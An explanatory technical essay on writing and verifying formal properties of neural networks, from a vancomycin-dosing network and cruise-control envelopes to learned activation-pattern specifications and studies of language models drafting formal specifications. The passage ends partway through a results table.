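> C(D, t) = D · ka / (V · (ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

Here ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, ke is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The contribution rises while absorption is faster than elimination and then falls. It peaks at t = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke), regardless of the dose. The height of the peak is k · D, where D is the dose and k is a constant for each patient.

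When the next dose is due, the blood already contains a concentration c. The new dose will add at most k times its size, so the total stays within the limit if

> for all c from 0 to L: c + k · f(c) ≤ L,

where f(c) is the dose the network chooses, with the patient's other measurements held fixed. The exponentials have disappeared into k, which is just a number by the time the verifier runs. The condition is linear in c and f(c), so an ordinary verifier can check it.

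Some invented constants make this concrete. Suppose ka is 1.0 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres:

```
time of peak   = ln(1.0 / 0.1) / 0.9           = 2.56 hours
k              = 1 / (50 × 0.9) × (0.774 − 0.077)
               = 0.0155 mg/L for each mg of drug
room for more  = 20 − 12                        = 8 mg/L
largest dose   = 8 / 0.0155                     = about 517 mg
```

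If the limit is 20 mg/L and the concentration in the blood is already 12 mg/L, the network may give at most about 517 mg. If it gives that much, the concentration will have fallen to about 7.1 mg/L when the next dose is due 12 hours later, and the network may then give up to about 835 mg.

The property covers only one dose, but a proof by induction extends it to any number. If the total has stayed within the limit so far, c is at most L when the next dose is due. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their contributions can only fall, and the new dose adds at most k · f(c). The property bounds the sum c + k · f(c) by L, so the total stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. The argument requires only that the interval between doses be at least as long as the time a dose takes to peak. Here the interval is 12 hours and the peak comes after 2.56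 hours. Sirman and colleagues checked this argument in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They wrote the network property in Vehicle, which produced both the queries for the Marabou verifier and the statement that the Rocq proof uses.

The property is stricter than necessary because it adds the new dose's peak to the old concentration as if the old drug stayed in the blood. In the example, the total never rises above about 17.7 mg/L. A network that gave slightly more than 517 mg would fail verification even though the patient would stay within the limit.

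At the limit itself, the largest safe dose is zero. The network could never satisfy the property there, because the researchers designed its output to be always slightly positive. They therefore use a separate rule above 99% of the limit, which only requires the dose to be below a tiny amount that they count as zero.

### Medical decisions outside the proof

A network that gave every patient almost no drug would satisfy all of these properties. Sirman and colleagues say that too low a concentration risks treatment failure, but their requirement has no lower limit. They trained their network only to show that a network could meet the specification, so they didn't evaluate how well it treats patients.

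Adding a lower limit would require medical decisions about its value and about what to do if it conflicts with the upper limit. Suppose a doctor also wanted at least 10 mg/L to remain just before the next dose. In the example, that would require a dose of about 954 mg, well above the largest safe dose. No dose would meet both limits, so someone would have to shorten the interval between doses, relax a limit or choose another treatment.

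The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. The gut absorbs vancomycin poorly, so doctors normally give it into a vein and use it by mouth mainly for bowel infections. If a nurse injected the 517 mg quickly, the concentration would rise by 517 / 50 = 10.3 mg/L, to 22.3 mg/L, which is over the limit. Even if the nurse gave it steadily over an hour, the concentration would reach about 20.7 mg/L. The derivation method would still work for a quick injection, with k equal to 1/V and a maximum dose of 400 mg. But neither the verifier nor Rocq could have detected that the original model described the wrong way of giving the drug, whereas a hospital pharmacist would probably notice at once.

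The proof also treats each patient's constants as fixed, but damaged kidneys eliminate vancomycin more slowly, and the drug itself can cause the damage. Sirman and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to 31.7% of patients. If ke fell from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example, each milligram would produce a peak about 10% higher, and the verified property would no longer be the right one. Someone would have to monitor the patient's kidneys and repeat the verification with new constants.

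The theorem also doesn't account for drug that was in the blood before treatment, because its total includes only the doses that the network has given. If the sensor measures all of the drug, the argument is easy to repair for a patient whose earlier doses have passed their peaks. The repaired argument doesn't cover someone who swallowed a tablet just before treatment began, because that person's concentration is still rising.

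The paper also wrongly describes two factors in the formula as negative when elimination is slower than absorption. Both are positive, as the worked example shows (1 / (50 × 0.9) and 0.774 − 0.077). The signs matter because Vehicle can't represent the exponentials exactly, so the researchers replace them with upper or lower bounds, chosen to overestimate the peak. Anyone who followed the text would choose the wrong bounds and slightly underestimate the peak. The specification in the paper's appendix uses the correct bounds.

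Vehicle passes the network property to Rocq as an assumption, and Rocq does not check the verifier's result, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole proof. Sirman and colleagues want future versions to supply a certificate that Rocq can check.

### Starting from a controller with a safety proof

Sirman and colleagues had to find their own argument that a condition on one dose protects the patient indefinitely. Control engineers have already developed equivalent arguments for some machines. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method, VerSAILLE, that reuses them.

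VerSAILLE starts from a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation, together with a proof that any controller obeying the rule keeps the machine safe forever. The proof includes an *invariant*, a set of safe states that the machine never leaves as long as it obeys the envelope. The network property follows directly:

> for every state x in the invariant, the envelope permits the action f(x).

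Suppose a car is approaching a slower one and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres of gap to slow to the other car's speed. If its controller decides once a second, the gap closes by another 10 metres before the next decision. A simple envelope would therefore always let the car brake fully, but let it keep its speed only when the gap is more than 20 metres. The network can choose any permitted action, for instance to save fuel or give a smoother ride.

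The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so this property isn't linear and most verifiers can't handle it. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Mosaic that replaces the curves with straight-line bounds, divides the problem into queries that an ordinary verifier accepts, and checks any counterexamples against the original formula. Verifying their cruise-control networks took between 47 and 300 seconds.

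They also applied the method to networks that tell a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes these as proof-of-concept networks inspired by early prototypes of the ACAS X family. The envelope came from an earlier safety proof by Jeannin and others. There is one network for each previous advisory, and Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for an intruder in level flight, leaving out "clear of conflict" advice:

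| Previous advisory | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe without time limit | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe without time limit | 0.28 |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a given rate | All unsafe | 3.66 to 5.45 each |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then to descend at the same rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft nearly collide. The two safe results assume that the intruder is flying level. The researchers found counterexamples for both networks when it was climbing or descending.

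Good average performance did not guarantee safety either. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind, and it did very well in tests. But verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

VerSAILLE still needs experts, but it lets other people reuse their work. Jeannin and colleagues had to understand how aircraft climb, how quickly pilots can change course and what counts as a collision, but others could then apply their envelope to eight networks without repeating that analysis. Sirman and colleagues hope for similar reuse with drugs. They say their proof applies to any oral medicine once the constants are changed, though someone would still have to confirm that the one-container model suits the medicine.

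### Networks that receive pictures

Both derivations depend on the network receiving meaningful quantities, such as a concentration or a distance, and a camera supplies only pixels.

*Perception contracts* are an attempt to solve this problem. A contract M states, for each true state x of the machine, which readings the network may give. For instance, it might allow any reading between 27 and 32 metres when the true gap is 30. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define two conditions that a contract must meet:

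- *Correctness*: if the machine is in a chosen set of safe states and the controller receives any reading that M allows, the machine stays in that set.
- *Conformance*: in every listed condition of light and weather, the network's reading is one that M allows.

Together, these guarantee safety. The first doesn't involve the network, so engineers can prove it from the machine's physics and its controller. The second is a requirement on the network alone, which Seshia and colleagues found hard to obtain. It only limits how wrong the network's estimate may be, without defining a pedestrian or a car, and the system requirement determines that limit.

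But proving conformance would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take in each state, and nobody has one. Researchers have instead compared the network's readings with the true values in collected data. Miao and colleagues also rely on domain experts to identify which features of the surroundings, such as fog or lighting, affect the network most.

Other researchers replace the camera and network with a simpler model of their errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table of error probabilities for each environmental condition, then combines it with the controller and the machine's motion. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies the closed loop using a surrogate model that produces the readings. In both cases, the result is only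 as reliable as the error model. Many safety claims leave such assumptions unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of guarantees for computer-controlled machines, reports that assumptions about perception accompany claims of safety less often than they accompany claims of feasibility or performance.

Miao and colleagues tested an imperfect contract on 45 simulated drives in which a car with camera-based cruise control had violated its safety requirement. Their program uses the contract to infer, from the network's reading, the set of states the car might be in, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. This made 33 of the 45 drives safe and lengthened the corrected drives by an average of only 2.8%. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to the contract, which they had learned from data and which did not cover all of the network's errors.

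## The view that properties can be learned from data and networks

Miao and colleagues learned their contract from data, and other researchers want to learn whole properties from data too. A large set of labelled photographs of stop signs contains much of the information needed to define a stop sign in pixels, and so does any network trained on it. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) propose building specifications directly on the trained network in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*.

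In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat even local robustness as a learned property, though an "extremely overfitted" one, because it generalises from one example only to a small box around it. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys similar work outside neural networks, in which programs infer rules about the order of events from examples of desired and undesired behaviour. These programs help because people find such rules hard to write and often get them wrong, but someone still has to sort the examples into desired and undesired.

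### Patterns of active nodes

A ReLU node is on when it outputs a positive number and off when it outputs zero. Two photographs of the same thing may differ in almost every pixel and still turn on mostly the same nodes. An *activation pattern* lists some nodes that must be on and others that must be off. The rest can be either.

To find the pattern for a label, a program runs the network on every training image with that label and counts how often each node is on. The user chooses a threshold δ. A node must be on if it was on for at least a share δ of the images, and off if it was on for at most 1 − δ. In one small example from the 2023 paper, a network with six nodes sorts points into two classes, and the ten points of one class produce three combinations. The last two rows apply the rule:

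| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 points | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 point | on | on | off | off | on | on |
| Pattern at δ = 1 | free | on | off | off | on | free |
| Pattern at δ = 0.9 | free | on | off | off | on | off |

(The paper prints nodes 4 and 5 of this pattern the wrong way round.) Lowering δ makes the pattern stricter, so one of the ten points no longer follows it at 0.9. The property to verify for a label c with pattern P is

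> for all x: x follows P implies label(x) = c.

Geng and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using networks from VNN-COMP. With δ at 0.99, the Marabou verifier proved that every possible image following the pattern for the digit 1 receives the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) and no test images of other digits. Small regions around the training images covered none of the test images. One test image was 0.53 from its nearest training image, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, but the network misclassified an image only 0.2 from that training image.

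The 84% coverage reported for MNIST in the paper's abstract applies only to the digit 1, whose images are unusually alike. Coverage for the other digits is between 71% and 82%, and the reported proof over all possible images also concerns only the digit 1. Coverage falls well below 99% because each node can exclude up to 1% of the training images and a pattern contains hundreds of nodes. At δ = 1, 99% of the test images of the digit 1 follow the pattern, but the property fails. The researchers could even construct images that follow the patterns of two digits at once.

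They also tried CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took seven images with known counterexamples at a radius of 0.012 and tried to verify only the nearby inputs that also follow the pattern. With δ at 0.9, the proof succeeded for three of the seven at ten times that radius, though each proof rules out only one wrong label. Patterns at this setting are also very strict. On MNIST, they fit only 3% to 14% of the test images, so the larger CIFAR10 regions may contain few real photographs.

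### Fitting the pattern to the proof

The 2024 paper by Geng and colleagues widens the patterns by removing nodes that the proof doesn't need. The basic algorithm removes one node at a time, reruns the verifier, and restores the node if the proof fails. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, this reduced the patterns from more than 700 nodes to about 500 and raised their coverage (the share of test images that follow them) to between 97% and 99%. The starting coverage was lower than in the 2023 paper, for example 70% instead of 84% for the digit 1. A faster version removes random groups of nodes. It runs the verifier about 30 times instead of more than 700 and reaches about 93% coverage.

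They also mined a pattern for the advisory "weak left" from an ACAS Xu network. In one kind of head-on encounter, the shortened pattern covers 32% of the region where this advisory applies, while boxes around three chosen points cover 4%.

These are large gains in coverage, but the algorithm treats a failed proof differently. When an expert's property fails, as with property 2 of ACAS Xu, someone has to find out whether the property or the network is wrong. The algorithm instead narrows the property automatically until the network satisfies it. The result describes where the network behaves consistently, which is useful for detecting attacks, but it can't establish that "weak left" is the right advice there.

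The method also hasn't scaled to large networks. For VGG-19, an image classifier, the researchers could only estimate patterns because verifying them was impractical. Each pattern covered about 40% of its class's training images and excluded every adversarial image the researchers generated from those images. This is encouraging, but attacks designed to follow the pattern might do better.

### A second network inside the property

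Activation patterns define a class using the network under test. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use another network instead. Suppose f chooses a driving command from a camera image and g only detects stop signs. The requirement to slow down for a stop sign becomes

> for all x: g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate".

The *reference network* g replaces the phrase "there is a stop sign". The verifier encodes the nodes of both networks as one set of constraints and searches for an image that makes g output "yes" and f output anything except "decelerate". Xie and colleagues needed only modest changes to Marabou to do this.

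Their experiments checked a simpler property that didn't involve driving: whenever the reference network g recognises a certain kind of traffic sign, the classifier f gives it the matching label. They used ten of the 43 kinds of sign in a German dataset, shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, and trained five pairs of networks for each kind. The classifiers had 36 hidden nodes and the reference networks had 15. The verifier proved the property for every pair. On MNIST, it found counterexamples in every case except one, which timed out.

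The traffic-sign result is surprising because the property covers every image of that size, including random noise, and two separately trained networks would normally disagree on some of them. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the result. Another possible reason is that some reference networks rarely output "yes". If g never outputs "yes", the property is true of any f, even one that ignores stop signs. Before relying on such a proof, an engineer would need to know how many real signs g recognises.

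The same construction can limit a property to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the property can exclude any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a limit, which someone still has to choose. Counterexamples on MNIST resembled digits with this condition and noise without it.

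All of these networks are tiny. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) contrasts Xie and colleagues' exact solving with its own approximate method, which can handle larger inputs and networks.

### The road characteriser

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to a network from Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. It acts as a standby for a conventional system. One requirement is that its output never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

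Verifying a second network on all the pixels would have been too slow, so the researchers attached a small one near the output:

1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. Engineers train a *characteriser* to reproduce these labels from the values in one of the network's last layers.
3. They run the training images through the network and record the range of each value in that layer, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring values.
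4. The verifier searches these ranges for values that make the characteriser output "bends right" and the remaining layers output "far left".
5. While the car is driving, a monitor gives a warning if any value leaves its recorded range.

The verifier can skip the earlier layers because both the characteriser and the steering output depend only on the values in the chosen layer. The monitor is necessary because the proof assumes that these values stay within the ranges seen in the training images, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. If a value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training and reaches 0.8 on the road, the proof doesn't apply to that image.

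Cheng and colleagues proved the requirement about steering far left, but they couldn't prove that the network never outputs a straight-ahead course on a right bend. They suspect a limitation of the network itself. For some features, such as traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance. A likely reason is that the last layers have discarded information that doesn't affect the output. If so, this method can't express requirements about information that a network wrongly discards.

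The characteriser can also miss a right bend, and the proof does not cover images where this happens. If γ is the probability of such an image, the researchers claim a guarantee of 1 − γ, provided the network's output is safe for the training images that the characteriser misses. This figure can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose one image in ten shows a right bend. A characteriser that misses 2% of the bends gives a guarantee of 99.8%. One that always outputs "no bend" still gives a guarantee of 90%, although the verifier has proved nothing about bends.

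### How a labelling error survives a proof

A property learned from faulty data can repeat the fault, which is why verification needs an independent source. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a network receives two numbers between 0 and 1 for each picture: x1 measures how red the main object is, and x2 how much snow covers it. It has one node:

```
h = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.2)
```

The network outputs "stop sign" if h is positive and "no stop sign" otherwise. The people who labelled its training pictures marked snow-covered stop signs as "no stop sign":

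| Pictures | x1 | x2 | Label in the data | Node h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop signs | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Stop sign | On |
| Scenes without stop signs | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 | No stop sign | Off |
| Snow-covered stop signs | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | No stop sign (wrong) | Off |

The network reproduces every label, and it would also score 100% on test pictures with the same labelling error. Mining gives "h is off" as the pattern for "no stop sign", even at δ = 1. The verifier then proves that the network gives this label to every picture that follows the pattern, including, wrongly, a stop sign under snow at (0.9, 0.9). In a larger network the proof would take more work, but the error would remain for the same reason.

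In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025), the property being verified may depend on the controller itself. The method compresses simulated camera images to a few numbers each and draws a region around those that belong to, say, left turns. A second network, the image generator, turns any point in the region back into an image, and the verifier checks that the controller steers left. The paper formally defines a left-turn image as one for which the controller steers left, although elsewhere it describes the labels as actions recorded in the simulator. Under the formal definition, an image where the controller wrongly steers left helps define where steering left is correct. The same dataset also trains both the controller and the image generator. Verification can still reveal sudden changes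 in steering between known images, but not a mistake the controller makes consistently.

### Independent references

A reference network trained on correctly labelled pictures would reveal the error in the snow example. If g outputs "yes" whenever x1 is above 0.5, the verifier can return (0.9, 0.9) as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues recommend training the reference network on a different dataset, preferably with a different architecture and settings. The labels matter most, because new photographs and a new architecture won't help if the labellers follow the same mistaken instructions. Both networks will then learn to ignore snowy signs, and no counterexample will exist. When the networks disagree, somebody has to look at the picture to find out which is wrong.

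The reference can also lose its independence when engineers connect it to the network under test. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to verify an image classifier. One of their properties requires that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the picture matches "wheels" more strongly than "ears". To avoid verifying all of CLIP, they learned a formula that converts the classifier's internal values into CLIP's. For one photograph of a plane, the classifier output "ship", while CLIP correctly output "plane" when given the photograph directly. When CLIP's labelling step received the converted values instead, it also output "ship", because the conversion had carried the classifier's error into the reference.

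The Audi characteriser has the same weakness because it depends on values from the network being tested. In the snow example, a characteriser that receives only h can't distinguish a snowy stop sign from an empty road. If people label the signs correctly, engineers will at least notice that the characteriser can't learn the labels, but with the original wrong labels it will appear to work perfectly.

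Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators, or testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV, might supply reference networks. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient reference and make an outside body responsible for its quality. But the reference could still give wrong labels, and its errors would affect every manufacturer. Developers could also train their networks to agree with a published reference, including where it is wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest public repositories too, but these have similar problems and no official body to answer for the errors.

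A yes-or-no answer also hides doubtful cases. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that perception components should report their uncertainty and the conditions in which they are reliable, and should output "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. If a reference network output "unknown" for snowy signs, engineers would have a reason to inspect those cases.

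### What an expert can review

Expert review could remove the circularity without a second network, but an expert can't judge a list of 480 nodes. Geng and colleagues leave translating their patterns into readable rules to future work. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) describes a way to derive logical rules from nodes whose values exceed a threshold. However, the conditions in a rule are sometimes true for inputs of other classes, and many of them may matter little to the network's decision.

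Pictures are easier to review. In the 2023 experiments, eight test images with other labels followed the looser pattern for the digit 1, and Geng and colleagues show several such images whose labels look wrong to a person. Checking images whose label and pattern disagree is therefore a good way to find isolated errors. It would not reveal the snowy stop signs, because their wrong label agrees with the pattern. To notice that problem, an expert would have to inspect images whose label and pattern agree, including enough snowy ones.

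The methods also differ in who chooses the concept:

| Method | Who chooses the concept | What defines it for the verifier | Would it reveal the snow error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | Whoever chose the dataset's labels | Nodes of the tested network | No |
| Region of steering images | Engineers, by choosing a range of steering commands | The controller's own outputs, in the formal definition | No |
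| Audi characteriser | Engineers, with people labelling images | A small network attached to the tested one | Only with correct labels and a layer that still distinguishes snowy signs |
| Separate reference network | Whoever writes the property | A network with its own training data | Yes, if its labels are correct |

Learning can remove the need to define a stop sign in pixels, but people still choose which concepts matter. Mangal and colleagues automatically generated 522 comparisons, such as "wheels more than ears", but from 18 attributes that people had already marked in the images. They expect domain experts to provide both the concepts and the comparisons in practice.

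Someone also has to decide what the network should do when the concept is present. Xie and colleagues' example formula requires the car to decelerate whenever a stop sign is visible. Even with a perfect stop-sign detector, the car would have to brake for signs that face another road, and after stopping at a junction it couldn't drive off until the sign was out of view.

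## The view that language models can write the properties

A language model has probably learned from highway codes and driving manuals that a car need not stop for a sign facing another road. Engineers could ask it to write the stop-sign property with such exceptions and translate it into a verifier's language. The expert would then only have to describe the system in plain words and approve what the model wrote.

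Language models' recent progress in writing proofs makes it easy to believe that they can also write the properties to be proved. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification cheap enough to use on much more software. Kleppmann argues that a model's mistakes do little harm in this work, because a small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again.

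No such program can check whether a property expresses what its author meant. Mathematicians had agreed on the one-line statement of Fermat's theorem for centuries before anyone proved it, so Claude started from a property that nobody disputed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Several studies test the claim more directly by measuring how well models write specifications.

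### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The project built on fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. A small test program, called the entry point, passes each input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 such programs exit normally on all inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The proofs assume a mathematical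 model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

Anthropic and Theorem chose one requirement for all 239 entry points, that the program never crashes, so nobody had to work out separately what each library should do. The fuzz tests determined where to apply it. The requirement is a shared property of ordinary software, like the rule about null pointers. Failed assertions are a partial exception, since a library's developers may have written assertions about what their own data mean. Even so, an image decoder could pass while returning the wrong picture every time. The project is strong evidence that a model can prove the properties it is given on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can choose them.

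Simple programs can already write many shared properties. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compares three language models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OLMo 3.1) with a short rule-based script and a plug-in for Frama-C, a verifier for C programs. The script and the plug-in insert standard safety conditions, for example that a program stays within the bounds of an array. On 355 programs, the verifier proved a higher average share of their conditions than of those from any of the models. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they could also write conditions about what a program should compute, which are harder to prove. However, some of the models' conditions were true of any program and so added nothing.

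### Translating requirements that engineers have written

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecVerify, a tool that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a requirement in English and the C code that should meet it. The model first writes a semi-formal version of the requirement using variable names from the code, then turns it into assertions, which the verifier ESBMC checks. Wang, Farrell and colleagues tested the tool on 58 requirements for nine aircraft systems from Lockheed Martin.

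The baseline was a pair of NASA tools, FRET and CoCoSim. Engineers using them rewrite each requirement in a restricted form of English and match its terms to the program's variables by hand.

| | SpecVerify with Claude | SpecVerify with ChatGPT | NASA's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements formalised, of 58 | 58 | 35 | 54 |
| Requirements settled by the verifier | 27 (47%) | 15 (26%) | 27 (47%) |
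| Settled, leaving out one system used for training cases | 14 of 45 | 2 of 45 | 14 of 45 |

The number of properties settled mostly reflects the performance of the verifiers, which often ran out of time. Comparing Claude's formalisations with the properties NASA's team had written by hand is a better test of the model's writing. Of the 58 formalisations, 46 (79%) were logically equivalent to the team's properties. For four of the other twelve, the team had probably written no property, because the logic it used could not express the requirement. Excluding those four raises the figure to 85%.

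Some of the disagreements came from human errors. In one control component, NASA's team had mistakenly connected a condition to the constant 0, so their tool ignored inputs above 50. The model's version didn't have this error. But the requirements document was partly wrong about how a system with three redundant sensors identifies a faulty one, and the model copied that error into its formalisation. NASA's team had also assumed that an aircraft's weight is greater than zero. This assumption isn't in the document, and the model didn't add it.

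Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025), in *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models*, found that language models did better on single assertions than on complete specifications. One tool wrote correct assertions for computer hardware 89% of the time, whereas GPT-4o's complete specifications for C programs often failed verification.

### From a description to a list of requirements

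Aircraft engineers had already written SpecVerify's 58 requirements. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from free text describing three scenarios with robots: delivering coffee, carrying objects for a user, and moving parts through a factory. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce queries for UPPAAL, a tool that simulates a system many times and estimates the probability of an event. For example, the query `P[<=600](<> delivered)` gives the probability that the coffee arrives within 600 time units.

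The researchers wrote their own list of 71 requirements and 72 queries to compare with the model's. They tested each stage separately and gave the later ones human-written input:

| Stage | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the requirements | The description | 43 of 71 captured at least in part, 28 missed |
| Decide which ones UPPAAL can check | The researchers' 71 requirements | 63 classified correctly |
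| Write the queries | The requirements that UPPAAL can check | 56 of 72 judged correct |

Tagliaferro and colleagues emphasise that 82% of the requirements the model extracted at least partly matched one of theirs. This figure doesn't count the requirements the model missed, and omissions are the more worrying error in safety work. The missed requirements included conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantees that a task finishes, and ways of detecting failure. In the scenario with the user, the model missed 15 of 26 requirements, including limits on battery charge and human fatigue, though it captured such limits in the other two scenarios.

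The model also added requirements that weren't in the text, such as a safe following distance. The researchers count these as errors, but a safety engineer might welcome some of them. Because this model added unstated requirements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure to add an assumption about an aircraft's weight does not reflect a fixed limit of language models.

The score for writing queries depends heavily on a second use of a language model, as a judge. Only 25 of the 72 queries were identical to the researchers' own, and the judge accepted 31 more as equivalent, including all 25 of the inexact queries in the factory scenario but only 6 of 19 in the other two. If errors at the three stages were independent, the stages together would turn roughly 44% of the checkable requirements into correct queries. The study has no human baseline, so it's unclear how many of the 71 a second engineer would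 have missed.

### Scoring a specification on examples

A judge is necessary because two correct specifications can look different. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a judge by testing each specification on examples. One of their 164 small programming tasks is to sort the list elements whose positions are divisible by three and leave the others alone. A complete specification has three conditions: the output contains the same elements as the input, the elements at positions divisible by three are in ascending order, and the other positions are unchanged. If a model omitted the first condition, a program could put zeros in all the sorted positions and still satisfy the specification.

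The researchers tested each specification on an average of 756 correct input-output pairs and 10 incorrect ones, which they made by introducing small errors into working programs. A specification passed if it accepted every correct pair, with a proof in Rocq, and accepted no incorrect pair. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs.

| Author of the specifications | Valid Rocq | Passed |
|---|---|---|
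| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% |
| Human experts (correct pairs only) | – | 30% |

Experts spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing the specifications in the last row, yet only 30% passed, because Gemini could not complete the proofs for the rest. A low score may therefore reflect a bad specification or a weak prover, and the best model's 28% is close to the experts' 30% under the same conditions. No specification that accepted all the correct pairs was found to accept an incorrect one, so overly permissive specifications were rare in this test.

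The models date from 2025 or earlier, and results in this area change quickly. On CLEVER, a benchmark that requires a working program and a proof as well as a specification, earlier systems succeeded on less than 1% of tasks. According to ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, Claude Code achieved high success rates on CLEVER in a later study, including in writing specifications.

Yang and colleagues gave every model a correct program along with the task description. A model could therefore do well by describing the program, but in practice engineers verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct.

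### When the program may be wrong

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models without this help. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 are correct and 903 give wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro received the requirement and the program and wrote a specification for Frama-C to check. The models were not told whether the program was correct.

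A correct program should pass verification against a good specification, and a faulty program should fail because it doesn't meet the requirement. If a faulty program passes, the specification is bad. It may be *weak*, meaning that it is too permissive to expose the error, or *misled*, meaning that it describes what the faulty program does instead of what is required.

One of the contest problems illustrates the difference. A first-order rhombus is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous shape, which gives 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on. The program must return the number of cells for order n, which is 2n(n − 1) + 1. Suppose a programmer writes 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, so that the program returns 5 for the first order:

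| Specification | Kind | Result for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| The result is 1 for the first order and grows by 4(n − 1) at each later order n | Faithful | Fails, as it should |
| The result is at least 1 | Weak | Passes |
| The result is 2n(n + 1) + 1 | Misled | Passes |
| The result is n² | Wrong | Fails, but for the wrong reason |

Failed verification does not reliably indicate an error either. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification like the first one for the correct program, but verification failed because Frama-C could not do the necessary induction. When given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the proof succeeded. Across the three models, 23% of specifications for correct programs passed when the models were given only the code, and 18% when they were also given the requirement. Judging the models by how often verification succeeds would therefore suggest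 that they work better without the requirement.

The full results, with both the requirement and the code, were:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that passed, of 500 | 126 (25%) | 73 (15%) | 78 (16%) |
| *Specifications for the 903 faulty programs* | | | |
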